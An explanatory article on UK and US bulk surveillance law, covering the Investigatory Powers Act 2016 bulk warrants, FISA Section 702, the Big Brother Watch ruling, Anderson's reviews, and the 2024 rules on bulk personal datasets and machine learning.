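# Mass surveillance powers in UK and US law and AI analysis of bulk data

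## How surveillance law divides collection, searching and use

Intelligence agencies in the United Kingdom and the United States gather communications and personal data about very large numbers of people, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Both countries allow this under certain conditions. Ministers, judges or senior officials approve the collection, analysts record reasons for their searches, rules limit what an agency may keep and with whom it may share information, and inspectors check the records afterwards. Legislators wrote most of these conditions assuming that an official would eventually read the material. Software can now do much of that reading, so it matters at which stage each condition applies.

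Six agencies carry out most of this surveillance. The UK's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) intercepts communications. MI5 works against terrorism, espionage and other threats inside the UK. MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service, runs human sources abroad. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and works closely with GCHQ. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers and analyses foreign intelligence, much of it from human sources. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is both a domestic intelligence service and a criminal investigation force. Congress has for that reason placed search restrictions on it alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

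### The stages of surveillance

Data moves through roughly six stages. An agency, or a company under its orders, copies the data (collection) and stores it (retention). An analyst or a program then searches the store, usually with a selector, which is an identifier such as an email address or phone number. The next stage, analysis, involves reading the results and working out who the people are and how they connect. The agency may then share what it has learned with other agencies or governments. Finally, someone may use it against a person, for example by refusing a visa or opening a criminal investigation. The permissions differ from stage to stage, so an agency can lawfully hold an email that none of its staff may lawfully look up.

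The leading European ruling on which of these stages intrude on privacy is *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), in which the European Court of Human Rights considered a challenge to British interception of cross-border communications. The Court held that privacy rights apply at four stages, with the intrusion increasing as the process advances: interception and initial retention; the application of selectors, mostly by automated means; examination by an analyst; and the later retention, use and sharing of the product. The UK government had accepted that there was an interference with the applicants' rights, but the Court rejected its argument that the only meaningful one came when someone selected a communication for examination. Intercepting part of a message stream and discarding it at once intrudes fairly little, but storing it is already an interference, even if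 only a computer can make sense of the stored form. The need for safeguards is greatest when information about a particular person is analysed or an analyst examines the content.

The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) objected that, under this sliding scale, access to data no longer counted as "a separate and further interference" with private life. The worry has some substance, because a court that assesses a regime as a whole can let a strong rule at one stage make up for a weak one at another. The judges accepted broad grounds for ministers' warrants because rules at other stages were strong enough to compensate. But they also required "end-to-end safeguards". Someone must assess at every stage whether the measure is necessary and proportionate, so an agency that can justify copying a cable's traffic must still justify searching it. The operation also needs independent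 authorisation at the outset and independent review afterwards.

### Content and metadata

Content is what is said or written in a communication. Metadata is data about the communication, such as who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long. UK law calls most of this communications data. Part 6 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, *Bulk warrants*, also uses the term "secondary data" for what agencies extract from messages in transit or in storage. Part of the statutory test is whether the data, once separated from the message, would reveal anything of its meaning, ignoring any meaning that arises from the mere fact of the communication. If someone calls a cancer clinic and then, within minutes, a sister and a solicitor, the records of those calls are only secondary data, though most people could guess from them what the calls were about.

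Governments have long treated metadata as less sensitive than content, and the Dutch government did so again when it intervened in *Big Brother Watch*. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, replied that the distinction went back to a 1984 judgment, before the age of the internet and the mobile phone. It cited Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, for the view that with enough metadata you would not need content. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that several pieces of metadata surround every piece of content, and that they can reveal a good deal even when the content is encrypted. In bulk, they allow an agency to map a person's contacts, movements and browsing. The Court was therefore not persuaded that acquiring metadata in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than acquiring content. It applied the same safeguards to both, though it left states free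 to write somewhat different rules for handling metadata. Another intervener, the digital rights group Access Now, had argued that machine learning made large datasets even more invasive, because algorithms can draw inferences from them.

### Targeted and bulk collection

Targeted collection gathers the data of a named person, account or device. Bulk collection gathers data without first naming the people it concerns, so most of it relates to people of no intelligence interest. The British warrants at issue in *Big Brother Watch* named no one. The agency chose the bearers (the channels that carry traffic along a cable) that it thought most likely to hold useful foreign communications, and apparently intercepted everything that flowed across them. Individuals became targets only when the agency then applied selectors. Because the purpose was usually to find unknown threats, the Court thought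 the requirement of reasonable suspicion used in criminal investigations was poorly suited to bulk interception.

American officials use the word "bulk" more narrowly. Executive Order 14086, President Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications), defines bulk collection as the collection of large quantities of data without specific identifiers or selection terms. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US watchdog agency, cites this definition. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications with the help of US companies. It counts as targeted under this definition because each acquisition starts from a selection term for a particular foreigner abroad.

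Many critics still call it mass surveillance because of its scale. Elizabeth Goitein, speaking for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there were 291,824 targets in 2024 (*Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2026). In 2011, the last year with a public total, the government collected more than 250 million internet transactions. Goitein thinks the annual figure is now closer to a billion. This is an extrapolation from the growth in targets, so it deserves some caution, but the government has declined to give even a rough estimate of how many Americans' communications it collects.

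Officials and critics can both describe the scale of surveillance accurately and still disagree, mostly because they count different things. A machine may scan a message, an agency may store it, and a person may read it, with fewer messages involved at each step. In upstream collection, which is one form of Section 702 collection, equipment scans internet traffic entering and leaving the United States for the selectors of foreign targets. Officials point out that the agency is looking for the matches. Critics point to everyone whose traffic was scanned, and to the correspondents who appear in the matches without being targets themselves, which the government calls incidental collection.

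The Dutch government presented bulk interception to the European Court of Human Rights as less intrusive than targeted interception. It argued that an agency intercepting a single suspect will probably analyse nearly everything it collects, whereas restrictions on examination keep most bulk material unread. This argument is only as strong as those restrictions. It also relies partly on the limited time people have to read the material, so it is weaker if a machine can read the rest.

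### Article 8 and the Fourth Amendment

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK, protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A state may interfere with this right if the interference is in accordance with the law, pursues a legitimate aim such as national security, and is "necessary in a democratic society". Judges interpret the last condition as requiring proportionality, which means the intrusion must not be excessive for what it achieves. In assessing this, they may ask whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

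To be lawful, surveillance must be based on a statute that people can find and that is clear enough to tell them when the state may resort to it. The European Court of Human Rights explained that the statute doesn't have to be so precise that people can predict an interception and adapt their conduct. States have wide discretion in deciding whether national security calls for bulk interception, but less in how they run it. Parliament has adopted the Court's terms in domestic law. Under *Bulk warrants*, a minister must consider a bulk interception warrant both necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the decision.

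The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and allows warrants only on probable cause, which is roughly a fair probability, based on stated facts, that the search will find what the government says it will. American courts first ask whether the government carried out a search or seizure. If it did not, the amendment does not apply, however much data the agency holds. Otherwise, the government usually needs a warrant. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether the president needs a warrant for foreign intelligence surveillance inside the country. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 partly to fill that gap, after a Senate committee found that the executive branch had improperly watched people for their political views. The act created the Foreign Intelligence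 Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, which sits mostly in secret and hears government applications to target individuals.

Citizenship matters more in US law. Article 8 covers everyone within a state's jurisdiction. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to a search of a foreigner's property abroad, and most American surveillance safeguards protect the "US person", mainly a citizen or lawful permanent resident. Presidents have narrowed the difference by executive action. A 2014 directive recognised that people have legitimate privacy interests regardless of nationality. Executive Order 14086, the White House's *Executive Order On Enhancing Safeguards For United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), permits signals intelligence only where it is necessary to advance a "validated intelligence priority"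 and proportionate to that priority. "Necessary" and "proportionate" are terms from European human rights law, but the order measures both against the government's own list of priorities, and a later president can revoke it.

### One email under two legal systems

Suppose a British woman in London emails an American friend in New York. The rule that governs the email depends on who wants it, whom they are targeting and where they collect it.

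| What the agency does | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| GCHQ copies the email from a cable | A bulk interception warrant is enough, because the recipient is outside the British Islands |
| GCHQ searches its store for the content of the Londoner's emails | The bulk warrant is not enough while the agency knows her to be in the British Islands |
| GCHQ searches its store for the New Yorker's emails | The search must serve an operational purpose that the warrant specifies |
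| The NSA targets the Londoner through a US email provider | Section 702 applies; no individual court order |
| The NSA or FBI targets the New Yorker inside the United States | An individual FISA Court order, on probable cause that she is an agent of a foreign power |
| The NSA targets the Londoner on a cable outside the United States | Executive Order 12333 applies; no FISA Court involvement |

In UK law, the limits on bulk collection and searching depend on where people are. *Bulk warrants* defines overseas-related communications as those that individuals outside the British Islands (the UK, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man) send or receive. An email from London to Manchester is therefore domestic even if its packets cross the Atlantic, although a bulk warrant also authorises the interception of such messages when the agency cannot carry out the warrant without collecting them. At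 the search stage, the agency may not use criteria that refer to a person known to be in the islands to find the content of that person's messages, a rule the European Court of Human Rights calls the "British Islands safeguard". However, if someone in London emails someone in New York, an analyst may still find the email by searching for the New York address.

US law also takes into account where the interception happens. OpenJurist's *Title 50*, an online copy of part of the US Code, gives FISA's definition of electronic surveillance, which includes acquiring the contents of a wire communication to or from a person in the United States, "if such acquisition occurs in the United States". Goitein points out that if an agency intercepts the same communication abroad, the statute mostly does not apply unless the agency is intentionally targeting an American.

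Nationality also matters, but only under US law. If the Londoner holds a US passport, the government cannot target her under Section 702 and needs an individual court order, whereas the British definition stays the same. If she flies to New York, she loses the safeguard for people in the British Islands but gains protection under US law, because Section 702 allows the government to target only people it reasonably believes to be outside the United States.

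### The Snowden disclosures and the laws that followed

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing classified documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, including the numbers, times and durations of calls. They described PRISM, under which US internet companies hand over communications to or from selectors the government gives them. They also showed that GCHQ was tapping fibre-optic cables on a large scale and sharing the results with the NSA.

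Congress responded with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which ended the bulk phone-records programme and required the government to use a specific selection term when seeking such records from companies. The Act left Section 702 in place, although Sledge (2026) notes in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that many of the disclosures concerned surveillance under that law. Section 702 did not expire until June 2026, and existing court orders allow the agencies to keep collecting until 17 March 2027.

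In Britain the disclosures led civil liberties groups to take the complaints that became *Big Brother Watch* to the European Court of Human Rights between 2013 and 2015. By the time the court ruled in May 2021, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had replaced the old interception regime, set out the bulk powers openly and added independent approval by a Judicial Commissioner. The court accepted that a state may choose to run bulk interception, but found that the old regime had breached Article 8. A minister had authorised the warrants with no independent body involved, the applications had not identified even the categories of selectors, and analysts could use selectors tied to identifiable people without prior internal approval. Under the 2016 Act, bulk interception warrants must specify the operational purposes for which analysts may select material for examination.

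## How UK bulk warrants work

Part 6 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 creates three kinds of bulk warrant. One lets an intelligence agency intercept communications, another lets it obtain communications data from phone and internet companies, and the third lets it hack devices and networks, which the Act calls equipment interference. The agencies had already been tapping cables and gathering phone records for years under older, vaguer statutes. The public learned about the phone records only in November 2015, when the government admitted that MI5 and GCHQ had been collecting them under a section of the Telecommunications Act 1984.

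### The three warrants

Only the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, or someone acting for them, can apply for a bulk warrant. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a Secretary of State (usually the Home Secretary or the Foreign Secretary) must consider the warrant necessary in the interests of national security. The minister may also cite serious crime, or the country's economic well-being where it bears on national security, but neither ground is enough alone. Every bulk warrant expires after six months unless the minister renews it with a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

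| | Bulk interception | Bulk acquisition | Bulk equipment interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency may do | Copy communications in transit and extract secondary data from them | Require a telecoms operator to hand over communications data | Interfere with equipment to obtain communications, other private information and technical data |
| Does it reach content? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must the main purpose be overseas-related? | Yes | No | Yes |
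| Can a minister issue it before a judge approves? | No | No | Yes, if urgent; a Commissioner must then decide within three working days |
| Approved in 2024 | 27 | 24 | 29 |

Bulk acquisition is the only one of the three without an overseas condition, so it suits MI5's domestic work. A warrant can require an operator to disclose the numbers, times and phone locations for calls between two people in Leeds, but not what they said.

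Equipment interference can mean installing software on a device or exploiting a weakness in a network. An agency needs bulk interference when it doesn't know in advance whose devices are relevant. Suppose GCHQ knows that an armed group operates in a foreign town but cannot identify its members. It might collect technical data from a large number of phones there, then look more closely at the few whose use matches the group's habits.

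The counts in the table come from IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). IPCO is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office. The Commissioner is the senior judge who leads the Judicial Commissioners and oversees the agencies' use of these powers. The counts are a poor guide to the scale of surveillance. A single warrant can cover an enormous amount of traffic, and a year-long operation needs approval more than once because each warrant lapses after six months.

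### Approving a bulk interception warrant

Suppose GCHQ wants to intercept traffic on cables between Britain and another region. The *Interception of communications code of practice* (2025) requires its application to describe the communications it expects to intercept, the companies whose help it needs and the purposes for which analysts will examine the material. The application must also explain why the interception is necessary and proportionate. More than one official inside the agency reviews the application before it goes to the minister.

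The minister must take the decision personally. Besides judging necessity, the minister must weigh the intrusion against what GCHQ hopes to gain, consider whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same result, and be satisfied that GCHQ has proper arrangements for storing, sharing and destroying the material. A Judicial Commissioner then reviews the minister's conclusions, and a bulk interception warrant has no effect until both have agreed, a requirement known as the "double lock". A Commissioner who refuses must give the minister written reasons, and the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide instead.

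How much protection a Judicial Commissioner's approval adds depends on how closely the Commissioner reviews the minister's decision. The Act tells Commissioners to apply the principles a court would use in judicial review. While the bill was before Parliament, critics feared that Commissioners would ask only whether the minister had behaved irrationally, a test that very few decisions fail. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner rejected that reading in a 2018 advisory notice, reasoning that so weak a test would not be an independent safeguard, and said that Commissioners would examine necessity and proportionality as courts do in human rights cases.

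Commissioners refused none of the 80 bulk warrants they considered under Part 6 in 2024. This may be because the applications were well prepared or because the judges were deferential, and the refusal count alone can't show which. There is some evidence that Commissioners push back in other ways. Across all the powers they review, apart from requests for communications data, they asked agencies for clarification in 93 cases that year. IPCO found that in most of these cases the agency provided enough information or revised the application so that it could be approved.

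A warrant's operational purposes must come from a secret list that the heads of the three agencies keep. A minister must approve each entry, which has to be more specific than "national security" or "serious crime". The Prime Minister reviews the list every year, and the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee the agencies, receives a copy every three months. However, a single warrant may specify every purpose on the list, in which case it hardly narrows what analysts may look for, and the limit has to come from the justification for each search.

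### From cable to analyst

Once the warrant is in force, GCHQ chooses which bearers to tap. The *Interception of communications code of practice* requires GCHQ to use its knowledge of how international traffic travels, along with regular surveys of the links, to find the ones most likely to carry overseas-related communications that serve the operational purposes. GCHQ must also collect as few purely domestic messages as its objective allows. The companies that run the cables must assist, and a separate order called a technical capability notice can require them to maintain the ability to do so.

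*Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016) describes how GCHQ processes traffic from the chosen bearers. David Anderson, a barrister with access to secret material, was then the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. GCHQ's systems first filter the traffic and automatically discard a significant proportion of it as unlikely to have intelligence value. They then run queries on the rest. The simplest queries look for a "strong selector", such as a known phone number or email address. Complex queries combine several weaker clues, none of which would identify anyone alone, in the hope of producing few false matches. They are more useful for finding people the agency doesn't yet know about, but they require it to hold a wider pool of traffic while the query runs.

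Analysts can open only what the queries return. The Act calls this step selection for examination, where examination means people reading, looking at or listening to the material. Selection must serve one of the warrant's operational purposes and be necessary and proportionate. Before gaining access, the analyst records why the search meets these conditions, and the agency later audits the records. No judge or minister approves an ordinary search in advance. An official who deliberately selects material in breach of the rules commits a crime and faces up to two years in prison. Honest mistakes can still do harm. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes cases in which GCHQ linked selectors to the wrong people and officers stopped innocent travellers at ports and airports.

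The agency must destroy its copies once it has no relevant grounds for keeping them. Those grounds include that the material is likely to become necessary later, so the rule is fairly flexible. The government gave the European Court of Human Rights more specific periods for the system under the older law. GCHQ immediately discarded traffic that it had checked only against strong selectors without finding a match. It held traffic for complex queries for a few days, and normally kept the messages it had selected for no more than a few months.

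### When the person is in the British Islands

If the British Islands safeguard prevents an agency from searching for someone's messages under the bulk warrant, the agency needs a targeted examination warrant, which goes through its own double lock. IPCO reports that Commissioners approved 104 of these warrants for intercepted material and 105 for material from equipment interference in 2024. The warrants may have covered more than 209 people, since one warrant can apply to a group with a common purpose.

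An agency needs the extra warrant only if its search criteria refer to an individual, it knows that the individual is in the British Islands at that moment, and it aims to find the content of that person's communications. For example, an analyst needs one to search for the email address of a man the agency knows is in Birmingham in order to read his emails. If the analyst instead searches for a phrase from a bomb-making manual, the criteria don't refer to an individual, so the bulk warrant is enough even if the man's emails are among the results. The analyst also needs no extra warrant for someone whose location the agency doesn't know. If an existing target flies into London, a senior official can authorise the agency to continue selecting that person's messages for up to five working days while it seeks a warrant.

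None of this applies to metadata. An analyst may look up the secondary data of a person in Birmingham under the bulk warrant alone, provided the search serves an operational purpose and is necessary and proportionate. Secondary data includes more than call records, and an agency may extract some of it from inside a message. The *Interception of communications code of practice* gives examples such as when and where someone took a photograph, or the contact addresses embedded in a web page.

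The government defended the difference by arguing that an agency often has to examine metadata to work out whether a person is in the British Islands, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted this. The argument is a good reason to allow a check on someone's location, but a less convincing reason to let an analyst map the contacts of a person whose British address is already on file, which the Act also permits.

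Some professions have extra protection at this stage. A senior official must approve a search that is likely to return confidential exchanges between lawyers and their clients. The Prime Minister must normally also approve a targeted examination warrant for the messages of a member of a UK legislature.

### Anderson's review of the bulk powers

Parliament passed these powers partly because of a review it received in the summer of 2016. Opposition parties and civil liberties groups had pressed the government to show that it needed the powers, so ministers asked Anderson to examine the "operational case" for the three Part 6 powers and for bulk personal datasets. The civil liberties group Liberty (2016) records that the government published his terms of reference on 7 June and that he delivered the report on 7 August.

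Anderson worked with a barrister, a former senior GCHQ technologist and a former head of intelligence at the National Crime Agency. They reviewed about 60 case studies from the agencies, questioned about 85 intelligence officials and checked their accounts against intelligence reports written at the time. For each power, they asked whether it had helped and whether the agency could have achieved the same result another way.

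The cases ranged from terrorism and child sexual abuse to hostage rescues in Afghanistan. Professional Security summarised two GCHQ cases involving computer attacks. In one, analysts used bulk interception to find malware that a criminal gang overseas had placed on a nationally important UK network, and police made arrests. In the other, GCHQ used intercepted data to connect a destructive attack on a European media company to other attacks. Such cases support bulk collection more strongly than most, because the victim usually doesn't know the attacker's identity and so cannot name a target at the start.

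Anderson found that bulk interception was vital across GCHQ's work. Most of its value came from metadata, though content mattered too. He judged that alternatives such as targeted interception, human sources and commercial cyber-defence products could not match it, even in combination. He found that bulk acquisition had contributed significantly to disrupting terrorist plots and had almost certainly saved lives. Its main advantage was speed, because an analyst can search everyone's call records in one place for a suspect's associates, whereas separate requests to each phone company take longer and may miss the connection. He also found a proven case for bulk personal datasets. Across all three powers, he found that the alternatives were often slower or less effective, and sometimes more intrusive or more dangerous for the people carrying them out.

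Anderson was more cautious about bulk equipment interference. The power was new in that form and had no record to examine, so his team relied on hypothetical examples and more targeted hacking operations. He found a distinct operational case for the power, though not yet a proven one, and expected the agencies to use it sparingly. But in December 2018 the security minister, Ben Wallace, told the Intelligence and Security Committee that GCHQ would need bulk warrants for a larger share of its overseas hacking than it had expected. By 2024 there were more approvals for bulk equipment interference than for bulk interception. The agencies have evidently found uses for the power, but nobody has published a comparable review of whether they could have managed without it.

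Liberty called the review rushed and objected to the presence of former agency staff on the team. The agencies also supplied the case studies, although the team's access to contemporaneous reports made these harder to embellish. The review's narrow scope is a more basic limitation. Anderson stressed in the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), a post published the same day as the review, that he had looked only at whether the powers worked and whether other methods would have done as well. He had not advised on whether Parliament should pass them or what safeguards it should attach. A power can help catch terrorists and still be disproportionate, so the review answers only part of the question a court would ask.

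Anderson's only recommendation was that a panel of independent experts advise on changing technology and on ways to reduce the agencies' intrusion into privacy. Parliament wrote the recommendation into the Act, and the Technology Advisory Panel now advises the Commissioner and joins some inspections.

### The Grand Chamber's test

The *Big Brother Watch* case concerned the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which Part 6 replaced. A smaller chamber of the European Court of Human Rights had found violations in 2018. According to Big Brother Watch's *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe’s highest human rights court* (2021), the campaigners thought that ruling did not go far enough. They took the case to the Grand Chamber, where 17 judges heard it in July 2019.

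The Grand Chamber had to adapt a test that earlier judges had designed for tapping individual suspects. That test required the law to say which offences could justify interception and which categories of people it could affect. Neither requirement made much sense for an operation meant to discover unknown threats. The European Court of Human Rights replaced it with eight matters that national law must define clearly:

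1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications;
3. the procedure for authorisation;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for passing it to others;
6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and when the agency must erase the material;
7. supervision by an independent authority with power to deal with breaches;
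8. independent review after the event, again with power to deal with breaches.

Judges weigh these together, but the end-to-end safeguards also include firmer requirements. The independent body that authorises the operation need not be a court, but it should know the purpose of the interception and which bearers or routes the agency is likely to tap. The judges accepted that an agency uses too many selectors, and changes them too often, to list them all in advance, but the authorisation must at least identify the types or categories of selector. If a strong selector points to an identifiable person, the agency must record a justification for using it, and someone inside the agency must separately verify that justification before the search.

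The 2000 Act met some of these standards. The judges thought that the old Interception of Communications Commissioner provided effective supervision, and they praised the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court where anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain without having to prove it. These strengths did not make up for the lack of independent authorisation and the two gaps in the control of selectors, so the judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8. They found a separate violation in the rules under which public bodies obtained communications data from companies.

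They also found that the bulk regime violated Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. Voorhoof (2021), in *Case Law, Strasbourg, Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, highlighted this part of the ruling because of its importance for journalists' sources. Analysts could use search terms connected to a journalist, and agencies could keep confidential journalistic material they had found by accident, without a judge or other independent body first deciding whether the public interest justified it.

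The European Court of Human Rights upheld, by 12 votes to 5, the rules under which Britain asked foreign agencies for intercepted material. Four of the dissenting judges, Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak, argued that a state should need the same independent authorisation to obtain data from an ally as to intercept it directly. Otherwise, they argued, it could avoid its own safeguards by asking an ally for the data. The majority relied on rules that prevented Britain from using requests to circumvent domestic law, and on the protections that applied once the material arrived.

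The fifth dissenter, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, rejected much more of the judgment. He agreed that Britain had violated the Convention but thought the majority conceded too much by accepting surveillance without a target, and wrote that it had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". He wanted judicial authorisation and the requirement of reasonable suspicion that the majority had thought unsuited to bulk interception. Adding safeguards would not easily resolve the disagreement, because he objected to collecting the data of unsuspected people at all.

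### Changes to the law and Liberty's challenges

The double lock supplies the independent authorisation that the old law lacked, but the 2016 Act follows the judgment less closely on selectors. Its list of what a bulk interception warrant must contain does not mention categories of selectors. The Act also has no general requirement for internal approval of each selector tied to an identifiable person. For most people outside the British Islands, these protections therefore depend on codes of practice and the agencies' internal procedures, which are easier to change than a statute.

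Ministers amended the Act in 2023 to protect journalists, using a remedial order, which is a fast-track way of correcting a law that breaches human rights. An analyst who wants to search bulk intercepted data for confidential journalistic material, or to identify a source, must now first get approval from an independent Judicial Commissioner. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 extended this safeguard to bulk equipment interference (*Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes*, 2024).

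Liberty, meanwhile, challenged the 2016 Act in the British courts. It first succeeded in April 2018, against Part 4, which lets ministers order companies to retain communications data. The High Court held that Part 4 breached EU law because the authorities could obtain the data for purposes other than fighting serious crime, and without prior review by a court or independent body. The government changed the law that year and set up an independent office to approve most requests. That office merged with IPCO in March 2024.

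In July 2019 the High Court rejected Liberty's argument that the bulk powers themselves were incompatible with Articles 8 and 10, holding that the Act's safeguards were sufficient. The judges assessed the scheme as a whole, much as the Grand Chamber would two years later, and the double lock counted heavily in its favour. The Court of Appeal upheld most of that decision in 2023. Liberty had won a narrower point in June 2022, when the High Court ruled that MI5, MI6 and GCHQ could not obtain a person's communications data from telecoms companies for ordinary criminal investigations without prior independent approval. IPCO now lists authorising such requests among its duties.

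Liberty and Privacy International, another campaign group, had more success with a complaint about how MI5 applied the rules. Documents that emerged during the 2019 litigation showed that MI5 had stored data obtained under warrants in systems where it could not be sure the data would be deleted on time. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully between late 2014 and April 2019, and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries despite signs of a problem. Ministers had continued to approve warrants during that period, although the law required them to be satisfied with MI5's arrangements for handling the material. The Tribunal declined to quash the warrants.

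## How UK agencies hold and use bulk personal datasets

The bulk warrants in Part 6 cover data that the agencies take from networks and devices. The agencies also hold databases that someone else compiled, such as an electoral roll, a telephone directory or a list of airline passengers. Part 7 of the 2016 Act defines such a database as a bulk personal dataset if it contains personal data about a number of people, most of whom are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the agency. Part 7 applies once the agency decides to keep the dataset and holds it electronically for analysis.

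An agency can use these datasets to identify someone from a partial description. Suppose MI5 hears that a man of about 30 flew from Istanbul to Manchester in a particular week to meet a suspect. Passenger lists might give it 200 candidates, and passport records might narrow them to three. By this point, MI5 would have searched the records of everyone on those flights without intercepting any communications.

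The agencies kept the practice secret until March 2015, when the Intelligence and Security Committee described it in a report. In October 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that the agencies' use of these datasets had breached Article 8 until that disclosure, but not after it.

### How agencies obtain datasets

Part 7 regulates keeping and examining a dataset, while the power to obtain one mostly comes from other laws. The Security Service Act 1989 and the Intelligence Services Act 1994 let the agencies obtain information they need for their functions. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give them information for those functions despite any duty of confidence, so a travel company could voluntarily hand over its customer records. A government code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), also covers datasets that agencies obtain through informants, surveillance or interference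 with property. According to the code, personal data is available on public forums in some countries, free or for sale. An agency that buys a dataset still needs authority under the 2016 Act to keep it, so buying data doesn't avoid the warrant requirement, although it can in the United States.

If GCHQ intercepts an email with a customer database attached, the rules on interception govern the database. A minister can issue a direction moving it into the dataset regime, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval. IPCO lists five such directions in 2024.

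An agency has three months to decide whether to keep a dataset it has received if the dataset was created in the UK, and six months if it was created abroad. During that time, staff may examine the contents only to identify the dataset, decide whether to keep it and under which rules, and prepare it technically for use. They may not use it in an investigation. However, they may delete records until most of the people left are of potential interest. The remaining set is then no longer a bulk personal dataset, and the agency can use it without a Part 7 warrant.

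### Class and specific warrants

Part 7 provides for two kinds of warrant, both subject to the double lock. A class warrant covers every dataset of a described type, such as airline passenger lists, while a specific warrant covers a single dataset. The minister must consider the warrant necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for economic well-being where it is relevant to national security. According to a table in IPCO's annual report, Commissioners approved 69 specific warrants and 89 class warrants in 2024 and refused one class warrant. A chart in the same report shows 98 class warrants.

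An agency needs a specific warrant, rather than a class warrant, if a dataset includes health records, if a substantial proportion of it is sensitive personal data, or if keeping it raises novel or contentious issues. Sensitive personal data means information about matters such as race, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sex life. The same restriction applies to "protected data", which is roughly private information comparable to the content of a message. A minister can add conditions on how analysts search protected data.

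The minister must also find the case for keeping health records "exceptional and compelling". IPCO cannot publish whether the agencies have used the power to keep them. It reports no breaches of the safeguards, but that does not show whether any agency has applied.

Dataset errors rose from 43 in 2023 to 120 in 2024, 113 of them at MI5. IPCO attributes the rise at MI5 to stricter audits of the reasons staff record for examining datasets. Most of the errors were typing mistakes in a person's details or in an identifier such as a phone number. The increase is therefore probably due more to weaker checks in earlier years than to a sudden decline in MI5's conduct.

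### The case for lighter rules

Until 2024, an agency needed approval from a minister and a judge to keep a telephone directory for analysis, just as it did for confidential travel records. In early 2023 the Home Office argued in a review that the safeguards were in some cases "disproportionate", Computer Weekly reported. The Home Secretary then asked David Anderson, who had reviewed the bulk powers in 2016, to examine the proposals for reform. In his call for evidence, IPA Review's *Specific Topics* (2023), Anderson asked whether Part 7 warrants suited every type of dataset and how long the warrants should last.

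The agencies were particularly concerned about machine learning, in which a program learns a task from large numbers of examples. A university or company can download a public collection of images or text and start training a model on it, but an agency first had to obtain a warrant if the collection contained personal data about enough people. Anderson told the House of Lords that the agencies had used machine learning for many years to translate, process audio and convert images to text (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023).

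In his *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023), Anderson endorsed lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, provided that a Judicial Commissioner approved applying those rules to each dataset or class of datasets.

Privacy International (2023) disputed the claim that technology had changed in ways Parliament could not have foreseen in 2016. It pointed out that Anderson's own earlier report, *A Question of Trust*, had discussed big data and machine learning at length before Parliament debated the 2016 Act. This is a good answer to that claim, but it is less effective against the complaint about telephone directories, because the Act's rules could have been too strict for them from the start.

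### Part 7A and the five factors

The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added Part 7A, which came into force on 14 October 2024. It applies if the nature of a dataset is such that the people in it "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". Officials must consider all the circumstances and five factors in particular:

1. the nature of the data;
2. how far the people concerned made it public or consented to its publication;
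3. how far an editor, or someone following professional standards, controlled its publication;
4. how widely known it is;
5. how far others have already used it in the public domain.

Under the *Bulk personal datasets* code, a dataset can meet the test even if none of the five factors applies, and can fail it even if several do.

The head of the agency, or an official acting for the head, authorises an individual dataset after concluding that it meets the privacy test and that keeping it is proportionate and necessary for any of the agency's functions. A Judicial Commissioner must normally approve the authorisation too, but reviews only whether the dataset meets the privacy test. The agency itself judges necessity and proportionality, although IPCO can inspect its reasoning later. A minister approves the agency's arrangements for storing such datasets, but not the individual datasets.

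The agency does not need a Commissioner's approval for each dataset if it first obtains a category authorisation. If a Commissioner agrees that the test applies to any dataset in a category, officials can add datasets to it for the next 12 months without asking a Commissioner again. "News articles published under editorial control" would be a fairly safe category, but "publicly available online material" would leave officials to make most of the judgements that a Commissioner would otherwise check. If a category authorisation lapses, officials can keep using the datasets they added under it for up to three more months.

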